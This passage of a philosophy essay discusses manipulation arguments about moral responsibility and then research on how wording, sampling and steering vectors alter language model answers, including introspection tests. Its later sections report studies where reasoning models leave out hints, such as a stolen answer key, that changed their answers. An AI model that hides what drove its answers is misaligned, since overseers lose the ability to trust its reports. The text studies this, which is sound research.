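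Pereboom's second example of good news, in which a fine journal accepts Plum's paper, works less well than the pay rise. If Plum is killing for money, a pay rise bears on his reasons because it leaves him less to gain. An accepted paper mostly just cheers him up. If a better mood is enough to stop him from killing White, his impulse was weak, but that does not show that he responds to reasons. This objection does not defeat the case, because Pereboom also stipulates that Plum would have refrained in some situations where his reasons were different.

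In a 2013 talk, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias raised another worry, that readers probably assume the scientists are intent on getting their way. If Plum had been more altruistic, they would have given him 16 or 20 units. In Case 4 nobody would have counteracted his altruism, and a more altruistic Plum might have spared White. So people who excuse Plum only in Case 1 may be responding to a real difference between the cases, since being more altruistic could not have led him to spare her in Case 1.

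To address this, Pereboom stipulates that the scientists' equipment cannot induce more than 15 units and that they have no other way of producing the decision. A slightly kinder Plum would then have spared White in both cases. Pereboom concedes that some readers may now be unsure whether Plum is excused, but reminds them that the scientists still calculated correctly that 15 units would guarantee the murder.

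Limiting the dose may not be enough, because patient scientists could wait for a day when Plum has had no good news. Suppose they also have only one chance to press the button. They then have much less power over Plum than the story first suggested. Each restriction makes the case a fairer test of compatibilism, but it also makes pressing the button more like the home team's defeat, which weakens the intuition that Plum is not responsible.

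### Comparing the button with bad news

Suppose the strength of Plum's egoistic reasoning would normally have been 12 units. In one version, the scientists' button raises it to 15. In another, hearing that his team has lost raises it to 15. He decides to kill White in both. The figures are invented to make the two influences equal in size. Most people would blame a man who killed someone because his team had lost, so anyone who excuses Plum when the scientists press the button has to find a difference other than size.

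In a deterministic world, the defeat guarantees the murder just as the button does, given everything else about that afternoon, so the guarantee alone cannot explain the difference. But the scientists know in advance what will happen, and the opposing team does not. Oisín Deery and Nahmias argued in 2023 that manipulation arguments require perfect prediction of this kind, and that a manipulator could not achieve it even in a deterministic world. De Marco and Cyr are not sure that this refutes the arguments. They consider versions in which the manipulated person has a small chance of falling unconscious just before deciding. Nobody can then be certain of the decision, yet the manipulated person still seems not to be responsible.

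Such versions also weaken the case for step 5. If people excuse Plum even when nothing determines his decision, it is less obvious that determinism explains why they excuse him in the other cases. Pereboom can say that factors beyond Plum's control still produce the decision, but then he is relying on something broader than determinism.

Intention is a more promising difference. In an earlier paper (2017), Deery and Nahmias argue, roughly, that the scientists are the source of the murder because their plan explains it better than anything about Plum does. This is plausible if the scientists would have intervened more strongly had Plum been kinder, because White's death would then depend much more on their plan than on Plum's character. It is less plausible once Pereboom limits what their equipment can do, because the plan would then have failed if Plum had been slightly kinder. His character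 therefore matters to the outcome much as it does when his team loses.

The manager's device resembles the limited button because the person using it can send only one pulse. If the manager thinks of the patients again, he can't intervene a second time. So even someone who accepts Deery and Nahmias's general approach has reason to think that she is responsible for her silence.

Fischer replies, as Pereboom reports it, that Plum can be responsible in Case 2, where the scientists finished their work at the beginning of his life. But in Case 1 they intervene directly in his deliberation, and Fischer denies that the process leading to the murder is Plum's own. Pereboom uses the resilience premise to answer that if the man who behaves badly after his team's defeat still owns his reasoning, so does Plum.

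Fischer could answer that the two influences reach Plum by different routes. Plum hears and understands the news, so he may realise that he is in a foul mood and make allowances for it. He has no such warning when the button is pressed, so he may have a better excuse, as with the manager's silent device. But hunger often goes unnoticed too. If a person's reasoning were her own only when she could notice what influenced it, she would lose ownership of it very often, which Fischer wants to avoid. Matheson adds that the scientists could easily change the route. They could hire a biochemist to start the selfish reasoning with a poison and a sound technician to keep it going with sounds too low for Plum to hear.

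### The hard line

These are all soft-line replies, which look for a relevant difference between Plum in Case 1 and an ordinary person in a deterministic world. A hard-line reply rejects step 1. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, advises compatibilists to take the hard line whenever they reasonably can, because incompatibilists can usually answer a soft-line reply by rewriting the story so that Plum meets the condition he was said to fail.

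McKenna also runs the argument in reverse. In Case 4, Plum grew up normally and is capable of remorse, resentment and pride. An open-minded person who has just learned about determinism should be undecided whether he is responsible. If there is no relevant difference between any case and the next, she should also be undecided about Case 3, then Case 2, then Case 1. McKenna thinks it is enough to show that we cannot simply assume Plum isn't responsible when the scientists act on him, since step 1 requires that assumption. He doesn't claim to prove that Plum is responsible in those cases.

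Pereboom responds that someone who starts out undecided need not stay undecided. He thinks that a clear case can properly help her judge an unclear one, and that Case 1 is clearer than Case 4. McKenna grants that Case 1 counts in favour of incompatibilism, but thinks real lives count against it and deserve more weight. He describes a woman whose childhood was shaped by a parent's slow death during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She came to believe that life should not be squandered, and most people hold her responsible for acting on that belief, although she did not choose the experience that led to it. Someone who began at even odds might become 60% confident in incompatibilism after reading about Plum, then return to 50% after thinking about this woman.

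The woman's values formed over years, whereas the button affects Plum for one deliberation, so her case resembles Case 3 more than Case 1. But McKenna was defending the hard line against the original Case 1, where the scientists produce Plum's every state. A hard-liner can accept the single button much more easily, because it only strengthens a tendency Plum already has, without changing his values.

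For this reason Matheson, a compatibilist, thinks Pereboom weakened his argument by revising it. Plum is the sort of person who reasons selfishly, and a motivational poster telling him to "just do it" might have had the same effect as the button, so Matheson does not think the interference excuses Plum.

He finds the original case more disturbing and defends it against Demetriou's objection that its Plum is not an agent. He suggests that after their first signal, the scientists could let each of Plum's states help cause the next, monitor the results and add a push only where needed. A friend does something similar when she badgers someone into doing what he has already agreed to do. The first signal would interrupt Plum's thinking, but so would the sound of a window breaking, and someone who stops thinking about philosophy to wonder whether there is a burglar is still an agent.

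The window example is almost the same as the slammed door, and it supports the resilience premise well. It is less helpful as a defence of the original case, because the window breaks once, while Matheson's scientists stand ready to correct Plum every time he begins to change his mind. The scientists are more like the colleague who watches the manager and slams the door whenever she thinks of the patients. That may be why Matheson, who believes this Plum is an agent, still cannot accept that he is responsible.

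Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, argues that the hard line fails even against the revised case. He imagines a mad scientist who at first controls only Plum's arm and makes it shoot White, though Plum has no desire to kill her. Hard-liners agree that Plum is not responsible. In each later case, the scientist intervenes one step earlier in the chain of causes, until he is manipulating Plum's brain. Moore thinks Plum still seems not to be responsible in the last case.

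A hard-liner can say that the cases differ in an important way. When the scientist moves Plum's arm, Plum's reasons have no influence on the shot, but when the scientist acts before Plum deliberates, the shot depends on how Plum then reasons and what he decides. This difference can be large even if the change from one case to the other is gradual, with no exact point at which Plum becomes responsible.

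Compatibilists can also say that Plum is to blame, but less than he would otherwise be. De Marco and Cyr report that Montminy and Tinney (2018) base this on how rarely Plum would refrain from killing in similar situations where he could gain by it. Suppose he would refrain in 60 of 100 such situations without the button but in only 10 with it. Doing the right thing has become much harder for him, so he deserves less blame. On this view, bad news with the same effect would reduce his blame by the same amount.

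Patrick Todd has argued that incompatibilists need to show only that manipulation reduces blame. He reasons that if it does, and determinism does not differ from manipulation in any relevant way, then determinism must reduce everyone's blame, which he thinks compatibilists cannot accept. Some compatibilists reply that they can accept it. Those who follow Montminy and Tinney can instead reply that manipulation and determinism do differ, because the button makes it harder for Plum to refrain than it is for most people, and determinism alone does not.

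### How people judge manipulated agents

Step 1 rests on an intuition, so it matters which features of the story produce that intuition. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) investigated this in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, using seven online experiments with 480 participants each. Each participant read one version of one of six stories in which one person or thing causes another to act and somebody dies as a result.

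In one story, a man called Cedric is having breakfast outside a bistro when something falls from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which sends Cedric backwards onto his head and kills him. Participants rated how far the businessman was morally responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. The researchers averaged these answers into a score from 1 to 7.

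The first experiment compared two extremes. In one version, a pigeon drops a nut, and the businessman kills Cedric on purpose because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. In the other, a tourist who wants Cedric dead drops a pill that makes the businessman desperately want to kill. Across all six stories, the person who killed on purpose scored 5.74 in versions like the first and 3.52 in versions like the second.

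The other six experiments added the tourist's features one at a time. The table gives the average score of the second person, who corresponds to the businessman. His conduct also varied between experiments, so the scores can be compared only within a row.

| Feature added to the first cause | Score without it | Score with it | Did it significantly lower the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a person | 2.77 | 2.75 | No |
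| Acting intentionally | 3.96 | 3.63 | No |
| Foreseeing the second person's action | 3.92 | 4.20 | No |
| Intending the second person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 | Yes |
| Intending the death | 5.44 | 4.87 | Yes |
| Bypassing the second person's normal reasoning, for example with a drug | 5.42 | 3.63 | Yes |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect. Among the versions in which the second person meant to kill, only those with bypassing had an average below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

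The smaller effects of intention may not be specific to manipulation. Murray and Lombrozo found that the businessman's intentions also lowered the tourist's score, although the businessman could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. People seem to hold each person less responsible when someone else intended the same result. The first person's conduct affected the second person's score significantly more than the second's affected the first's only in the experiments with bypassing.

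Murray and Lombrozo suggest that people consider how firmly an outcome depends on each person. Someone who intends a result will usually find another way if the first is blocked, so the result would still have happened in many slightly different situations. This fits Nahmias's suspicion that readers imagine the scientists increasing the dose.

The researchers conclude that ordinary judgments do not support both of the claims that manipulation arguments depend on. People excuse the manipulated agent when someone bypasses his reasoning, but determinism by itself does not bypass anyone's reasoning. If bypassing explains the intuition that Plum is not responsible, that intuition gives us no reason to excuse him in Case 4.

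The experiments are less informative about the button. A drug that makes a man desperately want to kill is close to the irresistible impulse that Pereboom's 15 units are meant to rule out. The experiments also had no version in which bypassing happened without a manipulator, for instance because the pill fell into the coffee by accident. Murray and Lombrozo cite a 2013 study by Adam Feltz in which a brain tumour reduced people's judgments of responsibility significantly less than a deliberate manipulator did. So the drug may have had such a large effect partly because somebody chose to use it.

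Surveys also cannot establish who is actually responsible. Pereboom thinks that most people start by assuming that wrongdoers deserve blame and fail to face what determinism implies, and he offers the four cases to correct them. He would not be surprised that they still judge Case 4 differently from Case 1. But he needs their reaction to Case 1 to be a reliable guide, and the experiments give some reason to think that they are partly reacting to the manipulator. He also accepts that a compatibilist who doesn't share his intuitions is not being irrational.

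Participants in an experiment closer to the manager's case would read that a pulse only shifted her attention and that she had the rest of the afternoon to think again. In one version a colleague would send the pulse to keep her quiet, and in the other a faulty hospital machine would send it by accident. If participants blamed her less only when the colleague was involved, they would probably be dividing the blame between her and the colleague, because she would have the same opportunity to think of the patients again in both versions.

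## How small disturbances change what a trained language model does

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can give a model the same question thousands of times, with and without a disturbance, and count how often the answer changes. Several teams have done this since 2025, partly with moral dilemmas. Nobody can repeat the manager's afternoon in this way to confirm that she would have reported her colleague without the slam.

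### From question to answer

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it turns an input into an output. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) describes the main stage of training, in which the model predicts the next token in large collections of human writing. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers usually then train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, so that it answers helpfully and avoids harm. After that, the weights normally stay fixed. They hold the model's learned dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in certain ways.

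A language model passes a question through a series of layers. Each layer computes long lists of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. The last layer yields a score for every possible next token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the computation to get the next one. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps in this way before they answer.

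Most current models are transformers, which use an operation called "attention". For each token, it calculates how heavily to weight the information from other tokens, then adds up the weighted information. This is arithmetic, and the name does not imply that the model concentrates or that its thoughts can wander. The experiments on where people look while they choose are therefore not direct evidence about this operation.

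### Two pairs of scores

Suppose someone describes the pharmacy manager's situation to a model and asks for a one-word answer, "report" or "wait". If the scores are a for "report" and b for "wait", and no other token has a real chance, softmax gives:

probability of "report" = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. The table uses invented scores and a temperature of 1. It shows what happens when a disturbance adds 0.3 to the score for "wait".

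| Score for "report" | Score for "wait" | Chance of "report" | Chance after adding 0.3 to "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.8 | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The same disturbance changes which answer is more likely in the first row but has almost no effect in the second. Similarly, a glance affects a person's choice between two snacks most when they like both about equally.

Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the highest-scoring option more often, and at a temperature of 0 it always does. The model in the first row would then answer "report" every time before the disturbance and "wait" every time after it. So a small disturbance can reverse an answer even when nothing in the process is random. Random sampling reduces the effect to a shift of a few percentage points in how often the model gives each answer.

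### Sampling, wording and added vectors

Random sampling is the nearest counterpart to the chance fluctuation in the manager's brain, but engineers add it on purpose and can switch it off. The program also usually takes its random numbers from a deterministic generator of the kind Dennett described. Sampling happens after the model has scored the possible next tokens, so in a one-word answer it resembles chance at the moment of choice, although Keshet denies that sampling is choosing. In a reasoning model, a token drawn early becomes part of the input for every later step and can send the reasoning in another direction, as a memory that happens to surface can in Mele's account.

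Irrelevant changes of wording are more like distractions, since they can alter the answer without bearing on the question. But a slammed door interrupts deliberation already under way, whereas the wording is there from the start. A particular wording may also push a model's answers in the same direction every time, in which case it is more like the order of names on a ballot than like a slammed door.

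The third kind of disturbance acts inside the model and resembles brain stimulation. Researchers replace the activations h at some layer with:

h' = h + αv

Here v is a vector, a list of numbers as long as h, which may represent a concept such as "ocean", and α sets how strongly it is added. A magnetic coil stimulates whatever tissue lies beneath it, but researchers can choose v to represent one particular concept. They can also observe everything else in the model as they add v. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* points out that all of a model's components can be inspected, though the principles by which they work together remain unclear. Researchers often add the vector again at every token of the answer, which makes the intervention more like a device that keeps firing than the single pulse in the manager's story.

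### Yes, no and the order of the options

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared language models with people on moral dilemmas. Their first study gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 collective action problems to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their recommendation. A second study with 474 new participants used reworded versions of the dilemmas, and a third used everyday conflicts from an online forum. The models showed both biases again, while people's answers stayed comparatively stable.

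Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgments were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral views of such models could not be upheld.

If a model says "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it, the model might be responding to the word "no", to the word's position on the page, or to the chance to reject something. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) separated these possibilities by varying each one independently. He ran 1.35 million trials on ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas, different amounts of reasoning and a temperature of 1.

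Every configuration showed at least one such bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning showed the largest. When the question printed "yes" first, the model was about 91 percentage points less likely to favour a course of action if favouring it meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". About 70 of those points came from the word and 21 from its position, though Huang had fewer usable answers than planned for this configuration. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, strongly favoured the affirmative verdict when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no" (0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum), although it seemed almost free of bias in the comparison that used "yes" and "no".

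Huang also asked each model to rate the courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 formats. These ratings gave him an estimate of the model's stance on each dilemma, from −1 for firmly against the course that sacrifices a rule to the greater good to +1 for firmly in favour. The biases were widest on dilemmas where the stance was near zero and disappeared where it was firm. He describes this with the same kind of curve as in the worked example:

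probability of favouring the course = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

θ is the stance, m is the push from the wording, and s measures how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The plus sign applies to one wording and the minus sign to its opposite. If m and s were both 0.2 (invented values), a model with a stance of 0 would favour the course 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a stance of 0.8, the figures would be 99% and 95%.

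Wording does not always affect a model that is near a tie. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, yet the words "yes" and "no" hardly affected it. Gemini 3 Flash also looked steady, but it was near a tie on only three, and the fitted curve suggests that closer dilemmas would have revealed large biases. A test made up of easy cases can therefore make a susceptible model look robust. The exact figures are less certain than the number of trials suggests, because there were so few dilemmas and all were familiar enough that the models may have been trained on them.

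Reasoning before answering often reduced the models' bias. Sonnet 4.5's bias, for example, fell by 0.70 from 0.91. In a somewhat similar way, the manager is more likely to recover her thought if she has the afternoon to reconsider. More reasoning did not always reduce bias, however. Maximum reasoning nearly removed Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for a position on the page but did not remove its preference for a word, and GPT-5.4-mini's bias rose, then partly fell, as the researchers requested more reasoning.

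### Steering with vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and other researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described persona vectors. They had two small open models answer questions under instructions to display a trait, such as flattering the user, and again under instructions to avoid it. They used the average difference between a model's activations in the two cases as a vector for the trait. Adding this vector to the activations while the model answered an ordinary question made the answer display more of the trait, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

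Later work applied the method to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in the model. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) recounts that steering the model with these representations changed its preferences and how often it behaved in ways its developers did not want. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) cautions against a close comparison with human moods, because emotions in people and animals reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, while the representations in Claude alter its output without doing that.

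A pilot experiment in *Under Pressure* (2026) suggests how far such a vector can move a close choice. It gave a model with about 2 billion weights four prompts that offered two options, one of them a shortcut. The model took the shortcut 51.8% of the time. Adding a vector for pressure raised this to 58.7%, and adding a vector for calm lowered it to 44.8%. On a single question, either change would correspond to moving one option's score by about 0.3, the amount in the worked example.

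The effects were reversed in a smaller model with 0.8 billion weights. It chose the shortcut 15.8% of the time undisturbed, 11.8% with the pressure vector and 27.2% with the calm vector. The calm vector therefore affected the smaller model more than the larger one, although the smaller model started further from an even split. It also made the shortcut more likely, contrary to what its name suggests. Four prompts are far too few to explain this, but the result shows that researchers still need to test a vector's effect on a given choice, because its label describes only how they obtained it.

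### Whether a model can report an added vector

The silent device in the manager's story gives her no sign that it has acted. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could report a comparable intervention. He computed a vector for each of 50 words by recording a model's activations when asked about that word and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added one of the vectors to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything.

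At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It had to report the injection before writing the word, so that it could not infer the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Adding the vectors did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which counts against the idea that they merely encouraged agreement.

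The model did not report most injections, but some of these still influenced its answer. When Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", the model wrote that it detected no injected thought and then that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections could dominate the answer or turn it into nonsense. When Lindsey only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers showed any sign that it had detected the concept.

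Lindsey also inserted an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and then asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intended if Lindsey had added the vector for "bread" to its earlier activations. The model's report therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, so an outsider could make the report false by changing them.

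Other researchers have questioned what such reports measure. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the apparent ability to detect injections came entirely from a general shift towards answering "yes". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that larger models may detect something but doubt that they detect an intervention on their activations. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often classified these trials as injections. Neither model could reliably tell the two apart when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain both why the models passed the test and why they confused the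 two kinds of trial.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Gemma-3-27B reported and named the injected concept, without claiming to see it in the image, on 34.7% of trials, and gave false alarms on only 0.3% of trials without an injection. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of the injections but named the concept in only 3.3%. The injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so the explanation that fits Llama-3.1-8B does not fit here. The gap between reporting and naming still suggests that a model can respond to a disturbance as unusual without having any usable information about its content, and an agent who lacks that information is badly placed to correct her reasoning.

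### Hints missing from the stated reasoning

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the steps that a reasoning model writes out before answering reveal what influenced its answer. It used 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a randomly chosen wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key.

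Some of these are not small interferences in the sense used for the manager. A professor's opinion is some evidence about the right answer, so a model that follows it may be responding to a reason, even if a misleading one. In another condition, Young only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, which is no evidence that it is right. The model switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or about 3%, compared with about 34% for the hints in words.

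Among the 10,276 answers that a worded hint had changed, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor and 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. A cruder keyword count found acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning but 28.6% of the final answers that users would read.

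These rates depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same cases a second way gave an overall figure of 82.6%. In an earlier study, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. He attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, his broader criteria for acknowledgment and possible changes to the model since the first study.

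A model that doesn't mention a hint resembles the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, who left out the position of the stockings when they explained their choice. But leaving out a cause does not make the rest of an explanation false. The manager's explanation of her silence is true even though it leaves out the door. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely, and the considerations it then writes down might produce the answer. To test this, researchers would have to change those considerations and see whether the answer changed.

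### The stability of learned dispositions

None of these disturbances alters the weights. If researchers remove the vector or restore the original wording, the model's probabilities of giving each answer return to what they were. Similarly, the slam that preceded the manager's silence did not change how she weighs reasons. Training does change the weights, and the change persists. Dolan reports that Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1 in their fourth study. The version that developers had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed the biases towards inaction and "no", but the version without fine-tuning and one fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments did not.

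Huang's results also suggest that a model's stance on a dilemma can be steadier than its one-word answers. The stance estimates varied across formats by only 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, and the decisions models stated in their own words closely followed those estimates, with a median correlation of 0.87. A reversed "yes" or "no" is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a stable moral disposition, because the format of the question may be obscuring one.

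However, the bias can be a stable disposition. GPT-5.6-Luna's bias towards the affirmative verdict appeared with every set of labels for which Huang measured it in full, and at every level of reasoning. Such a bias will not average out over thousands of users the way random sampling tends to. It is a greater risk to someone who relies on the model than an occasional unlucky sample.

Stability of this kind does not show that a model is an agent, much less that it is responsible for its answers. A spam filter can also have learned dispositions. It may block obvious fraud whatever the wording but let a borderline message through because of one irrelevant word, and nobody blames the filter for that. Instability near a tie does not show that a system isn't an agent either, since people's choices between snacks they like about equally are unstable in the same way.

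## Whether an AI system with trained dispositions can have control and responsibility

A slammed door interferes with the manager's deliberation because she was already reasoning in a way that was her own. Something can interfere with an AI system in this sense only if the system has a comparable way of reasoning. Suppose developers train a language model to advise hospital staff, and it learns to recommend reporting dangerous errors. Someone then describes the dosing error in slightly different words, and the model recommends staying silent. The rewording looks like an interference because it disrupts a disposition that the training formed. But the training changed how the model answers much more thoroughly than the rewording did, so someone could fairly ask why the training isn't an interference too.

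### Upbringing or programming

The answer depends on whether training is more like a child's upbringing or like the scientists' programming of Plum at the start of his life. If it is like an upbringing, the trained dispositions can be the system's own, and the rewording disturbs them as the slam disturbs the manager. If it is like the programming, and Pereboom is right that the programming removes Plum's responsibility, then the system never had the kind of control that a rewording could reduce, and the rewording would only make it a less reliable tool.

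Training an AI system resembles both manipulation and parenting. Developers choose the result they want, as the scientists who manipulate Plum do, and the model cannot refuse. But *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) points out that engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights, not the concepts and rules that emerge from it. In this respect they are more like parents, who can't decide exactly what a child will learn from their lessons, than like the scientists, who know that Plum will kill White in these exact circumstances.

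An AI system doesn't consent to its training, but children don't consent to their upbringing either, and nobody can assess their first values before they have any. A more important difference may appear later, when a person becomes able to question what she was taught. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, describe a soldier's son who absorbs his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uneasy, goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing the same. Training would look more like an upbringing if a system could, while the comparison with Plum would be stronger if the system's values could change only when developers retrained it.

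Retraining differs from initial training because the system already has dispositions that developers can override. Sekatskaya holds that an artificial agent develops freely when it changes in line with its own stable values, and that developers who overwrite those values without its consent are manipulating it. This is plausible for a system that really has values, and it fits Mele's verdict on Beth, whose values neuroscientists replaced. The objection does not apply to the first round of training, when the system had no values to overwrite. Some later corrections also seem harmless. For example, removing a model's bias towards the word "no" brings its answers closer to its own stance on the question, much as Buckareff's brain prosthesis helps its owner decide.

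### The argument from design

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that being engineered undermines a system's responsibility, whatever its capacities. They observe that philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name a capacity that robots lack, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. So they grant, for the sake of argument, a robot that has consciousness and emotions, reflects on its values and keeps the ones it finds best supported by reasons. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

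1. Whether an agent is autonomous depends partly on how it acquired its values and capacities.
2. An agent who acquired them through manipulation is not autonomous, even if its mind is just like that of an autonomous agent.
3. Engineers gave the robot its values and capacities, and this undermines autonomy as manipulation does.
4. So the robot is not autonomous, and therefore not responsible.

The first two steps come from Mele's theory, and many compatibilists reject them because they think only an agent's present capacities matter. The third step is doubtful even for someone who accepts Mele's theory. Beth lost values she already had, and this loss is part of what seems wrong with her case. A newly trained system has lost no values, so it is more like Plum in Case 2, whom scientists programmed from the beginning. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible in that case.

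In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) says that a designer intentionally makes or modifies something to give it a function, and that this function must explain much of what it does. Someone who alters one gene in an embryo to protect the future child from cancer has not designed the child in this sense, because the change explains very little of what the child will do. Dogs are a borderline case, since breeders shaped much of their behaviour. If design undermines autonomy at all, it undermines it for an agent's conduct in general, whereas a small interference threatens responsibility for one action at most.

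Gudmunsen concluded in 2023 that designed systems generally lack autonomy, though some kinds of design might avoid the problem. In a 2025 reply to Hakli and Mäkelä, Gudmunsen concluded more optimistically that every mainstream theory of responsibility allows for responsible designed agents. The theories differ in how severely they constrain the designer. The positions discussed in earlier sections suggest what some of these constraints might be.

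- If only present capacities matter, the designer has to build an agent that responds to reasons, or one whose actions fit its considered values. How it came to be that way makes no difference.
- If history matters as well, the agent must also acquire its outlook in an acceptable way. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, it would have to come to see itself, on good evidence, as a fair target of praise and blame. Developers who trained a model to write "I take responsibility" would not have given it that evidence.
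- If responsibility requires that earlier events leave the decision open, the designer also has to introduce real chance. Attaching a source of random numbers is easy, but she would have to place it where it doesn't turn the decision into an accident.

If Gudmunsen is right, we cannot excuse a system just because somebody made it. We have to ask what its makers left it able to do, and whether any existing system meets the constraints.

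### Habits, skills and blended abilities

Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, examine what kind of dispositions a system has, using distinctions the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in 1949. Some dispositions are passive. A glass is fragile without having done anything to become so, and stays fragile even if nothing ever hits it. Abilities, by contrast, take practice. A learner tries something, adjusts in response to feedback, and loses skill if she stops practicing.

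Ryle divided abilities into habits and skills, which he also called intelligent capacities. Someone who ties her shoelaces out of habit repeats a fixed routine without much thought. A mountaineer needs skill because no two climbs are alike. She has to watch for trouble and adapt, and she learns from each climb. Kasirzadeh and McGeer count moral reasoning as a skill.

They also distinguish a disposition's strength from its robustness. Strength is how likely the disposition is to appear in the conditions that normally trigger it, while robustness is how wide a range of conditions can trigger it. A dog that always sits for its owner but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit, but not a very robust one.

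Suppose one language model recommends reporting the pharmacist in 99 of 100 runs under the question's usual wording, but usually recommends silence under eight of ten equivalent wordings. Another recommends reporting in 80 of 100 runs under each of the ten. The first model's disposition is stronger under the usual wording, but the second model's is more robust. Testing robustness requires rewording the question, because repeating it in the same words measures only strength. A hospital that tested only the usual wording would choose the first model and might not discover its sensitivity to wording until a nurse phrased the question differently.

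According to Kasirzadeh and McGeer, programs that follow fixed logical rules have only passive dispositions. A chess program of this kind never develops an answer to a strategy, even if an opponent keeps beating it that way. Reinforcement learning systems do acquire abilities, through rewards and penalties. Kasirzadeh and McGeer call these abilities "blended" because they do not fit the human pattern. The system can keep them without practice, and engineers can copy them whole into another system. A system that drives a car is not slow to brake because of tiredness, as a human driver might be. But a simple system may fail when conditions differ only slightly from those in its training, and people find such failures hard to predict because the same conditions would not trouble a person. More advanced systems adapt better, though still less well than humans.

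This affects what counts as a small interference, because we can't judge how much a cause changes a system by how trivial the cause looks to us. Relabelling two options would hardly affect the manager but may change a great deal in a model, while a door slamming in the user's office changes nothing in the model.

Language models fit this account imperfectly. Developers often fine-tune them with reinforcement learning, for example by having people compare two answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Kasirzadeh and McGeer describe practice as something an agent does intentionally, but in fine-tuning an outside procedure makes the adjustments. A released model's weights also normally stay fixed, so it does not learn from one conversation to the next the way Ryle's mountaineer learns from each climb. Within a conversation, however, it can take account of a correction, so its ability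 looks more like a skill there.

Kasirzadeh and McGeer think skilled people are responsible in a modest sense, because they regulate their own performance, notice their lapses and can explain what they were trying to do. They leave open whether reinforcement learning systems could do this. A system may get better at a game without understanding why one strategy beats another. If future systems came to respond to reasons, they would be responsible in the modest sense, but moral responsibility would also require sensitivity to moral reasons.

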